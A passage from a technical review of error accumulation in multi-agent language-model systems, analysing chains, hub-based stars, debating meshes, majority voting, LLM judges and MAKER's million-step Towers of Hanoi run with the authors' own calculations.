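Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply this reasoning to agent systems. They model a system as a network without loops, whose agents exchange messages and finally take an action. They prove that no such network can do better than an ideal decision maker with all the outside information that entered the system. This is because the final action depends on the correct answer only through that information plus some randomness, and processing information, even with randomness, can't improve the best decision it allows.

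They also work out what a chain loses at each handoff. Suppose the final agent assigns probabilities to the possible answers and pays a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the right one. The extra expected penalty for working from the last message instead of the original problem is

*I*(*Y*; *M₀* | *M₁*) + *I*(*Y*; *M₁* | *M₂*) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*_L₋₁ | *M*_L)

where *L* is now the number of messages. Each term is the useful information in one message that the next one lacks. No term can be negative, so a later handoff can't make up for an earlier loss. A term can be zero, though. An agent that correctly updates 48, A, 4 to 68, A, 4 discards the 48, but nobody needs it any more.

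The theorem compares ideal users of information, and language models fall well short of ideal. An agent may fail to work out the right answer even though its message contains everything needed to do so. A later agent with more time or a better method could then succeed without new information, so accuracy can rise along a chain without contradicting the inequality. Ao and colleagues note that reasoning models do better by using more computation on the same evidence.

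The ceiling applies only while each agent is confined to its predecessor's message. Several changes remove that restriction:

- Access to the original problem lets a later agent start again, which can undo the losses in the handoffs.
- A checker, such as a program that runs the code, adds information if its verdict does not already follow from the message. Rereading the message does not.
- New evidence from a search or a measurement can lift the system above what even an ideal reader of the original material could achieve.

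The model's own knowledge also belongs on this list. An agent that reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can correct the statement because it learned in training that the capital is Canberra, but it has no such knowledge of whether the previous Value was 68 or 71. This may partly explain why factual claims are easier to repair in a chain than intermediate results.

### A relay that hides the question

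To test their theory, Ao and colleagues gave language models 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A single GPT-4.1 mini agent that read the question directly was right 90.7% of the time. In the relays, only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent read only the text from the one before. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

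These losses are real, but they are weak evidence about ordinary chains. The prompt for the three-agent relay required the first agent to analyse what the question asked and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. The prompt did not require the agent to copy the answer options. If the analysis left them out, the last agent had to choose a letter without knowing what the letters stood for. A chain that passes on the complete state does not have this problem.

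Accuracy fell much less when Ao and colleagues asked agents to pass on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. On a smaller set of 50 questions, three agents reached 75.2% accuracy with probabilities, losing about 2.8 percentage points per stage, and 58.1% with prose, losing about 8.5. But the agent that writes the probabilities is allowed to answer the question and the agent that writes the prose analysis is not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

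In a test of new evidence, a single agent working with a set of invented entities scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. On MMLU, where the model could already answer most questions, accuracy with access to Wikipedia was 87.2%, slightly below that of the agent working alone.

He measured information loss in production research agents, at the point where an agent reads search results and writes its next turn. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent named that result or used its distinctive words in the next turn 57% of the time. Counting the other 43% as lost information probably overstates the loss, because some results deserve no mention and an unmentioned result may still be in the agent's context and be useful later.

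### Long runs by a single model

A single model that carries out many steps in one conversation is also a kind of chain, except that it can reread everything it has written. This causes a separate problem, which Sinha and colleagues measured with the running-sum task described earlier.

With one number to add per turn and no written working, all but the smallest models tested were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under *pⁿ*, a 50% chance over 15 turns implies a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn (calculated for this reference), well below the model's starting accuracy. Per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on, so the formula's first assumption, constant accuracy, also fails, which makes *pⁿ* too optimistic here.

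Long inputs are one possible cause, since models often do worse as their input grows. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier turns of the conversation themselves, made a chosen share of the answers wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse than at the start even with an entirely correct history, which must be an effect of length. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

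Larger size did not cure the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, yet still got worse after a faulty one. Two other changes did help:

- Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out hidden reasoning before each answer, kept the same accuracy however many earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.
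- Models without thinking lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, which left fewer old mistakes in view.

Asking a model to check its earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up the available context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

Each agent in the twelve-step chain starts with a cleared context, which is the strongest form of the second remedy. This gives a chain of fresh agents one advantage over a single long conversation, as long as the state contains everything the next step needs. The running sum and the twelve-step task meet that condition, but software with a long history of design decisions might not.

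Written working also determines how much a model can do in one turn. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six looked-up numbers at once. In a companion test, the models could not multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. With thinking, and a required accuracy of 80%, the longest sums in a single turn were:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
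| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These figures date from September 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 would very probably get much further. The difference between writing out the working and not doing so matters more here than the record figures. It supports the suspicion that the judge in Parks and Alharthi's star, which has no room to write out its arithmetic, could seldom recalculate a step.

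It is less certain how often self-conditioning occurs outside such controlled tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found something similar in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They caution that judging whether a step in these runs was correct is often subjective.

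### Pipelines that keep the question in view

Most practical pipelines let later agents see the original request, which should make errors easier to fix. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split each answer into single factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that had less support from reference facts and a language model's judgement.

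In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. A separate measure of factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes to individual claims help explain why both fell. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened and 7.3% became worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or were "overcorrected", meaning that a later agent distorted or needlessly removed a true claim, so some of the drop in the hallucination score came from agents saying less.

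The results don't show that passing answers along caused the improvement, because each position in the chain seems to have had its own model. GPT-5.3's average score is 0.417564, exactly the average of the first-agent scores in the two kinds of chain. LLaMA-3-70B's average is 0.272413, the same as the last agent's score in the three-agent chains. The response counts also match. So GPT-5.3 almost certainly wrote every first answer and LLaMA every third one, with DeepSeek-V3 in between (an inference made for this reference). LLaMA might have scored 0.272 without reading the other models' answers. However, a single model scored 0.371 when it revised its own answer, against 0.418 for one attempt, which suggests that revision does have a real effect.

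Jamshidi and colleagues describe their chains with the same kind of equation as Parks and Alharthi. The score after each agent is *α* times the previous score, plus a contribution from the prompt and some noise. The process is stable if *α* lies between −1 and 1, and if *α* is also constant, each average change should be smaller than the one before. But if DeepSeek-V3 always came second, the average score fell by 0.071 at the first handoff and by 0.079 at the second (calculated for this reference), so a constant *α* in that range does not fit. This is unsurprising if a different model did each step.

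*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a pipeline of three agents that answers multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. A *repair* occurs when an agent turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a *harm* occurs when an agent does the reverse. These correspond to *r* and 1 − *p* in the equation for runs with repair.

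The table gives the accuracy of simple pipelines on two of Barrak's three tests. In a simple pipeline, each agent passes the question and the current answer to the next. The two tests are PythonIO, a set of programming problems, and AGIEval, a set of questions from standardized exams.

| Planner, executor, critic | PythonIO | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 91.3% |
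| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 91.6% |

On PythonIO, only the last agent seems to have mattered. Gemini alone got 99.2% of the problems right, so GPT-4o as critic must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in more than a quarter of them. On AGIEval, the same critic mostly kept what Gemini gave it and did far better than three copies of GPT-4o. In terms of the recursion, the critic behaved as if *L* were close to 0 on PythonIO and close to 1 on AGIEval. A critic that ignores the earlier agents' work doesn't pass on their errors, but it also discards what they got right.

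Barrak also tested a structured handoff that checks each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format. The mixed pipeline in the middle row scored 98.4% on PythonIO with this handoff. Three copies of Claude Sonnet improved from 61.4% to 97.6% on the same test, but stayed at about 79.5% on LogiQA, a test of formal logic. Better reasoning alone can't easily explain such a large gain on PythonIO. Badly formatted or hurried answers may have caused many of the original errors.

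An agent may see evidence of an error and still not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Copies of Claude read each complete record and marked where the error entered, where it became visible, and whether anything in between contradicted it. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information from the state.

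These figures can't give a repair rate, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any in which an agent caught the mistake and finished the job. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, this would have failed because the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

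## How merging independent proposals at a hub slows the growth

An agent in a chain can seldom repair a wrong number it receives, because the number looks like any other. In a star, the hub can ignore one agent's mistaken proposal before the error enters the shared state, so the next step starts from a correct state. Merging independent proposals therefore makes new errors smaller or rarer, but it does not correct errors already in the input, which all the agents share.

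### Averaging and the square root of *k*

Suppose *k* agents each carry out a step and make independent fresh errors with mean zero and variance *σ*². The hub passes on the mean of their Values, so the state receives the mean of their errors. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the errors has variance *kσ*². Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², leaving *σ*²/*k*. The typical fresh error is therefore *σ*/√*k* instead of *σ*.

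The rest of the chain's growth law stays the same. With a slope *L* of 1, the typical error after *t* steps falls from *σ*√*t* to *σ*√(*t*/*k*), and the cumulative error over *T* steps falls from about ⅔*σT*^(3/2) to about ⅔*σT*^(3/2)/√*k*. Both errors fall by a factor of √*k*, however long the run is. With four agents the factor is 2, as Parks and Alharthi predict for both the star and the mesh.

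Averaging lowers the curve without changing its shape. With four agents, the typical error reaches 1.73*σ* at step 12, compared with step 3 for a single agent per step. Averaging delays the cumulative error less. A star with four agents matches the chain's twelve-step total after about 19 steps, so four times the proposals allow only about 60% more steps (both figures calculated for this reference). The curve's slope is lower at every point, but as in a chain, it keeps rising unless *L* is below 1 or later agents repair old errors. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the agents share.

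### How well the experiment fits

Parks and Alharthi state that the measured ratios, 1.77 for the star and 1.69 for the mesh, are both within sampling variance of 2. They also report standard deviations over the 100 trials, so readers can check this claim. The last three rows of the table were calculated for this report.

| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cumulative error | 843 | 950 | 952 |
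| The same as a share of the mean | 40% | 77% | 80% |
| Chain's mean divided by this mean | 1 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| Approximate 95% interval for that ratio | – | 1.40–1.97 | 1.46–2.08 |

The claim holds for the star but is borderline for the mesh. The mesh's interval ends just below 2, and a slightly different method that uses the logarithm of the ratio puts the upper end almost exactly at 2. The intervals are also wide. The star's is consistent with anything from about two to slightly more than four independent attempts per step, so the agreement with theory is only weak evidence for it.

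The standard deviations are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If the star were a chain with half the noise, its totals would be half as large and vary half as much from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 420. The actual figure is 952, higher than the chain's. A mechanism that removed all the error from some runs and left others as bad as before would produce a large spread. If 43% of the star's runs had no error and the rest resembled the chain's, the mean would be right and the standard deviation would be about 1,220 (again calculated for this reference). The star's actual behavior seems to fall somewhere between these two cases.

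That is less surprising given that neither the star's judge nor the mesh's majority vote takes an average.

### What an average, a vote and a judge can remove

The three rules remove different errors. In the table, which uses made-up proposals, the correct Value is always 68.

| Four proposals | Average | Majority vote on exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 67.8, 67.9, 68.1, 68.4 | 68.05 | no winner |
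| 68, 68, 68, 680 | 221 | 68 |
| 68, 71, 71, 71 | 70.25 | 71 |

Averaging works well when the deviations are small and go in both directions, as in the top row. A strict vote can't pick a winner there because no two agents agree. When one number is absurd and the other three are good, voting works better because it removes the 680 completely, while averaging still gives it a quarter of the weight.

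Averaging does not even reduce the expected size of such an error. Suppose each agent misplaces a decimal point once in a hundred attempts. Four agents will include a misplaced decimal about four times as often, and the average will shrink it to a quarter, so the mean absolute error is unchanged. The √*k* rule for cumulative error assumes that the agents make modest slips all the time, so it does not describe any gain from rejecting the absurd values that probably inflated the chain's total. (A median, the middle of the sorted proposals, would handle both the top row and the row with the 680.)

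Neither rule helps in the bottom row, where most agents are wrong. A judge could help there by selecting the single 68 or redoing the step, but it could also write 71 in any of these cases.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared judging with voting. They stored 81,390 pools of eight answers to multiple-choice questions and applied different selection rules to the same pools, so only the rule varied. A randomly chosen answer was right 42.5% of the time, the majority vote 63.8%, and the answer a language-model judge ranked first 69.0%. Weighting each vote by the judge's ranking gave the best results, just under 71%.

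The judge's advantage depended on how common the right answer was. On questions where between an eighth and five eighths of the model's attempts were correct, the judge beat the vote by 7.9 percentage points. Where more than five eighths were correct, it did 3.2 points worse than the vote, because it sometimes overruled a correct majority. Its advantage also shrank as the number of answers to choose from grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to no clear difference with 14 or 16.

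The experiment's design probably exaggerates the judge's advantage over voting. To get varied answers, Ji and colleagues suggested a different option in each prompt and asked the model to consider it, though the model was free to choose another. A weak model may defend whatever option it is shown. When Mimo v2.5 answered with its reasoning switched off, a vote over sixteen answers was right only 20% of the time, while DeepSeek's choice from the same answers was right 58% of the time. Voting might do better with ordinary repeated sampling.

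A judge that ignores the proposals and solves the problem again is one more fallible agent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports results separately for cases in which the majority was right and cases in which only a minority was. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a model that re-solved the problem was right in 77% of the majority-correct cases and 35% of the minority-correct cases. On competition problems from the AMC, it scored 75% and 4%. Re-solving therefore lost about a quarter of the answers that a simple vote would have got right. The paper's method, in which a model looks for the evidence that separates the competing solutions, scored 97% and 65% on GSM8K. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a new answer from several attempts.

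For the twelve-step task, these results support using a judge that compares the leaves' working and looks for the line where they diverge. The judge there could not write out such a comparison.

### Where the vote takes place

The effect of voting is easiest to calculate when each step is either right or wrong. Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability *p* = 0.9, independently of the others, and one mistake makes the whole run fail. With one agent per step, the probability of completing twelve steps correctly is 0.9¹² = 0.28.

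With three agents per step, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.972. A twelve-step run then succeeds with probability 0.972¹² = 0.71. With five agents, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and the run succeeds with probability 0.90.

The alternative is to run three complete chains and vote once on their final states. This takes the same 36 attempts as a vote of three at each step, but the result is far worse. Each chain is right with probability 0.28, and the chance that at least two of three are right is 3 × 0.28² × 0.72 + 0.28³, or about 0.19. The vote has made matters worse than having a single chain. Intermediate arrangements fall in between (all figures calculated for this reference):

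| When three agents compare results | Chance of a correct final state |
|---|---|
| After every step | 0.71 |
| After every 2 steps | 0.55 |
| After every 3 steps | 0.45 |
| After every 6 steps | 0.30 |
| Only after step 12 | 0.19 |

On average, 3.6 of the 36 attempts go wrong. If the agents vote after every step, the run fails only when two of these mistakes fall in the same step. If they vote only once, at the end, the run fails when mistakes fall in two different chains, even at different steps, which usually happens with an average of 3.6 mistakes. An early vote stops a mistake while the other two agents are still right, but by step 12 those agents have probably made mistakes of their own.

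A majority vote also makes the more likely outcome even more likely. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable solvers combine, says that voting "amplifies above chance". A chain that is 90% accurate at each step has a better than even chance of success for only six steps. Beyond that length, adding more chains and taking a strict majority vote at the end lowers the chance of success further, to 0.06 with eleven chains.

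These figures assume that a right answer needs more than half the votes, which is too strict if the wrong answers differ. Two wrong agents always agree on a yes-or-no question, but two failed chains may well end on different values after twelve steps of decimal arithmetic. If wrong results never coincide, one right chain out of three ties with two different wrong ones, and breaking such ties at random raises the chance of a right final answer from 0.19 to 0.34. With eleven chains, the most common answer would be right 87% of the time, since two matching results are enough to win. A final vote can therefore work well on tasks with many possible wrong answers, provided that nothing steers the chains toward the same one. With a vote after every step, scattered errors raise the chance only from 0.71 to 0.79, because the right answer usually has a majority already.

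### MAKER and a million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at every step on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, using MAKER, a system developed mostly at the company Cognizant. The puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, dependent steps (Cognizant, 2025). In earlier tests, single models had solved it reliably with up to five or six disks. MAKER made every move correctly using the small model gpt-4.1-mini, and its agents had no tools.

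Each agent makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a strategy, and it writes the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program collects answers from such agents until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. That answer becomes the input to the next step. If an agent is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

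*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

The formula is easier to read as odds. One agent's odds of being right are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the winner's odds are that number raised to the power *k*. For a task of *s* steps, the chance of a faultless run is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)⁻ˢ

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At exactly that rate, a million-step run has effectively no chance of success with *k* = 1, a 35% chance with *k* = 2 and a 99.9% chance with *k* = 3 (calculated for this reference). Each extra vote of margin allows a task about a thousand times longer, which is why the *k* needed for a given chance of success grows only as ln *s*. They aimed for a 95% chance and estimated that they needed *k* = 3.

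This rule uses its calls better than a vote with a fixed number of agents, because it stops early when the agents agree and continues when they don't. In the example with *p* = 0.9 and twelve steps, *k* = 3 would need about 3.7 answers per step on average and succeed with probability 0.98, while a fixed vote of five agents would succeed with probability 0.90 (calculated for this reference).

Before counting votes, the program discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average accuracy. However, they tended to occur at the same steps, and without the filter the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain. The filter in the published code also rejects any position that does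 not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so part of the reliability comes from conventional software.

Most steps were settled after three votes, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially. The exception was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and some agents read the list backwards. They thought disk 14 was on top of a peg when the top disk was actually disk 2, so they moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. Meyerson and colleagues print two sample wrong answers that make this same move, but one puts disk 13 at the start of the list and the other puts it at the end. Answers had to match exactly to be counted together, so these two were counted separately. If the vote had compared only the moves, the illegal move would have gained votes at this step.

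### What MAKER leaves out

The prompt gave the agents a strategy for solving the puzzle, which was to move disk 1 clockwise if the previous move had left it alone, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Following that strategy takes attention but no planning. Meyerson and colleagues say that they studied execution, with the strategy and the division into steps both given in advance. For most real projects, finding the right steps is a large part of the work, and voting on whether each step follows the plan can't correct a bad plan. The success also comes from a single run, although the vote counts followed the predicted pattern closely enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

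A preliminary extension lets agents choose the steps. Some agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With more votes, accuracy reached 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. There are well-known ways to split up a multiplication, so this is only a small step towards open-ended planning.

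In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting at every step fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a one-dimensional board must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes 195 moves with 13 pieces of each colour, and Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle.

| Pieces per colour | One attempt per step | Vote (*k* = 3) | LEAD |
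|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

At most steps the model almost never erred, but at a few its error rate was above 50%, and one such step is enough to ruin the run. By MAKER's formula, raising *k* at these steps makes the right answer less likely to win the vote. With *p* = 0.4, its chance of winning is 23% at *k* = 3 and 2% at *k* = 10 (calculated for this reference).

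LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, first asks several agents for the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and uses these sequences to vote on the disputed move. This helps because the model often finds a step hard only when it starts there. At GPT-5.2's hardest step on a board with 15 pieces per colour, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier, an improvement that ten more identical attempts could not provide.

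Pushkin and Abbé present the puzzle as a potential limitation of MAKER, but their voting baseline leaves out MAKER's filter. They doubt that a filter would catch errors the model is confident about, but in this puzzle it might, because the typical mistake was to drop or add a piece in a long row of one colour. That leaves a board of the wrong length, which a program that counts the cells would reject, much as MAKER's filter rejects a position with a missing disk. So MAKER might have done better than the table suggests, although errors that leave the board at the right length would still get through.

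Other follow-ups have mostly been theoretical. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of its design principle of cross-checking at each small step. It describes the match as structural, because its theorems concern deterministic checks and MAKER's votes are random samples. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) combines small steps with votes among different models. It calculates that five independent agents with a 5% error rate each have a joint error rate of 0.11%, and that using up to thirteen agents lowers this to 3.4 per million. The paper also reports a 14,700-fold gain in reliability in three business applications. That figure matches 5% divided by 3.4 per million, so it probably comes from the formula and not from a count of failures (our inference).

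### Redundancy, the drawn graph and the hub's own errors

MAKER can be drawn as a chain of a million steps with several agents at each one, or as a star repeated a million times. The success formula is the same either way, and contains the accuracy of an attempt, the margin of votes and the number of steps. By this formula, a chain with a vote at each step would have the same protection as a star with the same number of agents and the same voting rule, though Parks and Alharthi did not test such a chain. A star whose leaves divide the work has the same diagram but lacks that protection. The protection comes from the number of independent attempts at each step, together with a rule that can tell good attempts from bad. The connections between agents matter to the extent that they determine whether the attempts stay independent and which agent writes the result.

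The last of these is the star's remaining weakness, because every state passes through the hub and the hub's errors accumulate as they would in a chain. In the example with five agents and *p* = 0.9, a perfect hub gives a 0.90 chance of a correct run. If the hub introduces an error into 1% of the states it writes, the chance falls to 0.80, and at 5% it falls to 0.49. Adding leaves cannot raise the chance above the hub's own success rate, which is 0.89 over twelve steps at a 1% error rate. At a hub error rate of about 9%, the star does no better than one agent working alone (calculated for this reference).

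The same holds for numerical errors. If the hub adds its own independent error with variance *σ*ₕ², each step contributes *σ*²/*k* + *σ*ₕ², and the second term does not shrink as *k* grows. Under this model, a judge whose typical error was about a quarter of a leaf's (again calculated for this reference) would lower the predicted ratio from 2 to 1.77, the value Parks and Alharthi measured. A slight correlation between the leaves' errors would explain the measured ratio equally well.

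MAKER avoids the problem because its hub is a few lines of code that count matching answers. This works when correct answers are identical, as moves and positions are. For essays, plans or most software, something has to decide whether two different texts amount to the same answer, usually another language model with its own error rate.

A large system may also need several hubs, which can lose information even when they make no mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares one supervisor that counts nine yes-or-no votes with a hierarchy in which three leads each collect three votes. If each lead reports only its majority, the supervisor can no longer tell five wrong votes from four, and four wrong votes can win if two fall under one lead and two under another. With independent voters who are right 90% of the time, the supervisor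 errs in 0.09% of cases when it counts all nine votes and in 0.23% when it sees only the three majorities (calculated for this reference). If each lead instead reports its number of yes votes, the supervisor can add them up and get the same result as if it had counted all nine votes itself.

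## What agents gain and lose by reading each other's answers in a mesh

Agents in a mesh answer independently, read each other's proposals, revise their answers and then vote, with no hub whose own mistakes go straight into the shared state. Researchers call this kind of exchange multi-agent debate, even when nobody asks the agents to take opposing sides.

Parks and Alharthi count votes only after the agents have read each other's answers and revised their own. A vote on the four independent answers might have achieved much of the mesh's advantage over the chain without any exchange. Separating the effect of voting from the effect of exchange would take another set of runs in which the vote on the independent answers determined the state. Those runs would need half as many model calls.

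### What revision can change

The example from the first section shows how revision can affect the vote, in which the most common answer wins. The correct new Value is 68. An agent that writes 71 has miscalculated 48 × 1.25 as 63 instead of 60, and one that writes 66 has added 6 instead of 8.

| What happens | First answers | First vote | Revised answers | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent spots its own slip | 68, 68, 68, 71 | 68 | 68, 68, 68, 68 | 68 |
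| A correct minority persuades | 68, 71, 71, 66 | 71 | 68, 68, 71, 68 | 68 |
| A wrong majority converts the correct agent | 68, 71, 71, 71 | 71 | 71, 71, 71, 71 | 71 |
| A wrong answer spreads | 68, 68, 71, 66 | 68 | 68, 71, 71, 71 | 71 |

In the first row, the exchange corrects an agent but doesn't change the state, because the vote had already rejected the 71. In the second, an agent that had multiplied wrongly reads "48 × 1.25 = 60" in another agent's working and checks its own product. In the third, the state is wrong with or without the exchange, but the exchange removes the three-to-one split, which was the only sign of an error. A judge, or a program that collects more answers when agents disagree, could have acted on that split. In the fourth, the exchange introduces an error into a step that the first vote had got right.

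Only the second and fourth rows change the result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an exact formula for the gain over the first vote:

gain = *H* · *R* + *N* · *I* − *V* · *D*

Here *V* is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, *H* is the share where some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it, and *N* is the share where no agent has it. *R* and *I* are the fractions of *H* and *N*, respectively, that are right after the exchange, and *D* is the fraction of *V* that is wrong after the exchange.

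Suppose the first vote is right on 80% of questions, and at least one agent has the right answer on another 12%. If the agents correct a third of that 12% after reading each other's answers, accuracy rises by 4 points. But if the exchange also makes one in twenty of the vote's correct answers wrong, the whole gain is lost (calculated for this reference). So when the first vote is more accurate, the exchange has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

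### When agents only count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate by itself does not make agents more accurate on average. In their model, each agent works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read.

Suppose an agent's urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so the agent is right with probability 0.7. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a ball for each. On average 3.5 of the answers are right, which gives 10.5 right balls out of 15, or 0.7 again. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale. This holds only if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it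 reads, as it does at the start when copies of one model all read each other.

The argument depends on a right answer and a wrong one adding the same number of balls. An agent that could tell good reasoning from bad would add more weight for the right answer, and its accuracy would tend to rise. The theorem therefore describes agents that count answers without checking them, and only experiments can show how closely language models resemble such agents. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a second theory, in which one response that strongly fits the correct answer raises the expected accuracy of the next round.

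Exchanging answers can make a group less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because the agents' mistakes can come to coincide. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they first talk until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is also right only 70% of the time (calculated for this reference).

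### Experiments that compare debate with voting

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the twelve-step task. The table compares the vote on the agents' first answers with the vote after debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

| Test | One agent | First vote | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
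| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of all seven tests | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on medicine and everyday knowledge, but much worse on arithmetic, the test closest to the twelve-step task. The agents' loss of independence can't by itself explain the fall in group accuracy to 67% on arithmetic. Even if two of the five agents had been right in every group that failed, the agents' average accuracy would be about 80%, just below that of a single agent (calculated for this reference). Debate therefore probably made the individual agents worse at arithmetic, although Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy across rounds as essentially flat.

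Debate reduced accuracy much less with a larger model. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and 93.7% after five rounds of debate. Choi and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised arithmetic accuracy after five rounds from 67% to 89%, but the average over all seven tests was still about 75%, below the average for voting alone.

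A debate also gives each agent more attempts at the question, so a fair test has to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of thinking again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with a "reflection" condition, in which three agents revised their answers for as many rounds as in the debate but saw only their own previous responses. The test had 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and the models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

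After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Debate used twelve answers per question to get these small gains and the vote used only three, although Batra and colleagues call the vote compute-matched.

The change in agreement was larger. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than with reflection. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. In separate twelve-round runs, three reflecting agents were about as effective against error as 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, while three debating agents were only as effective as 1.02 to 1.07, so a final vote could correct almost none of their errors.

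Zhao and colleagues report more favourable results for debate. They compared the majority answer of four debating agents after three rounds with a vote over twenty independent answers. Across eight tests, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

Most of Qwen's gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which its accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, its average gain falls from 3.2 points to 0.8 (calculated for this reference). OLMo's gain was spread over more subjects, but debate lowered its scores on both mathematics tests.

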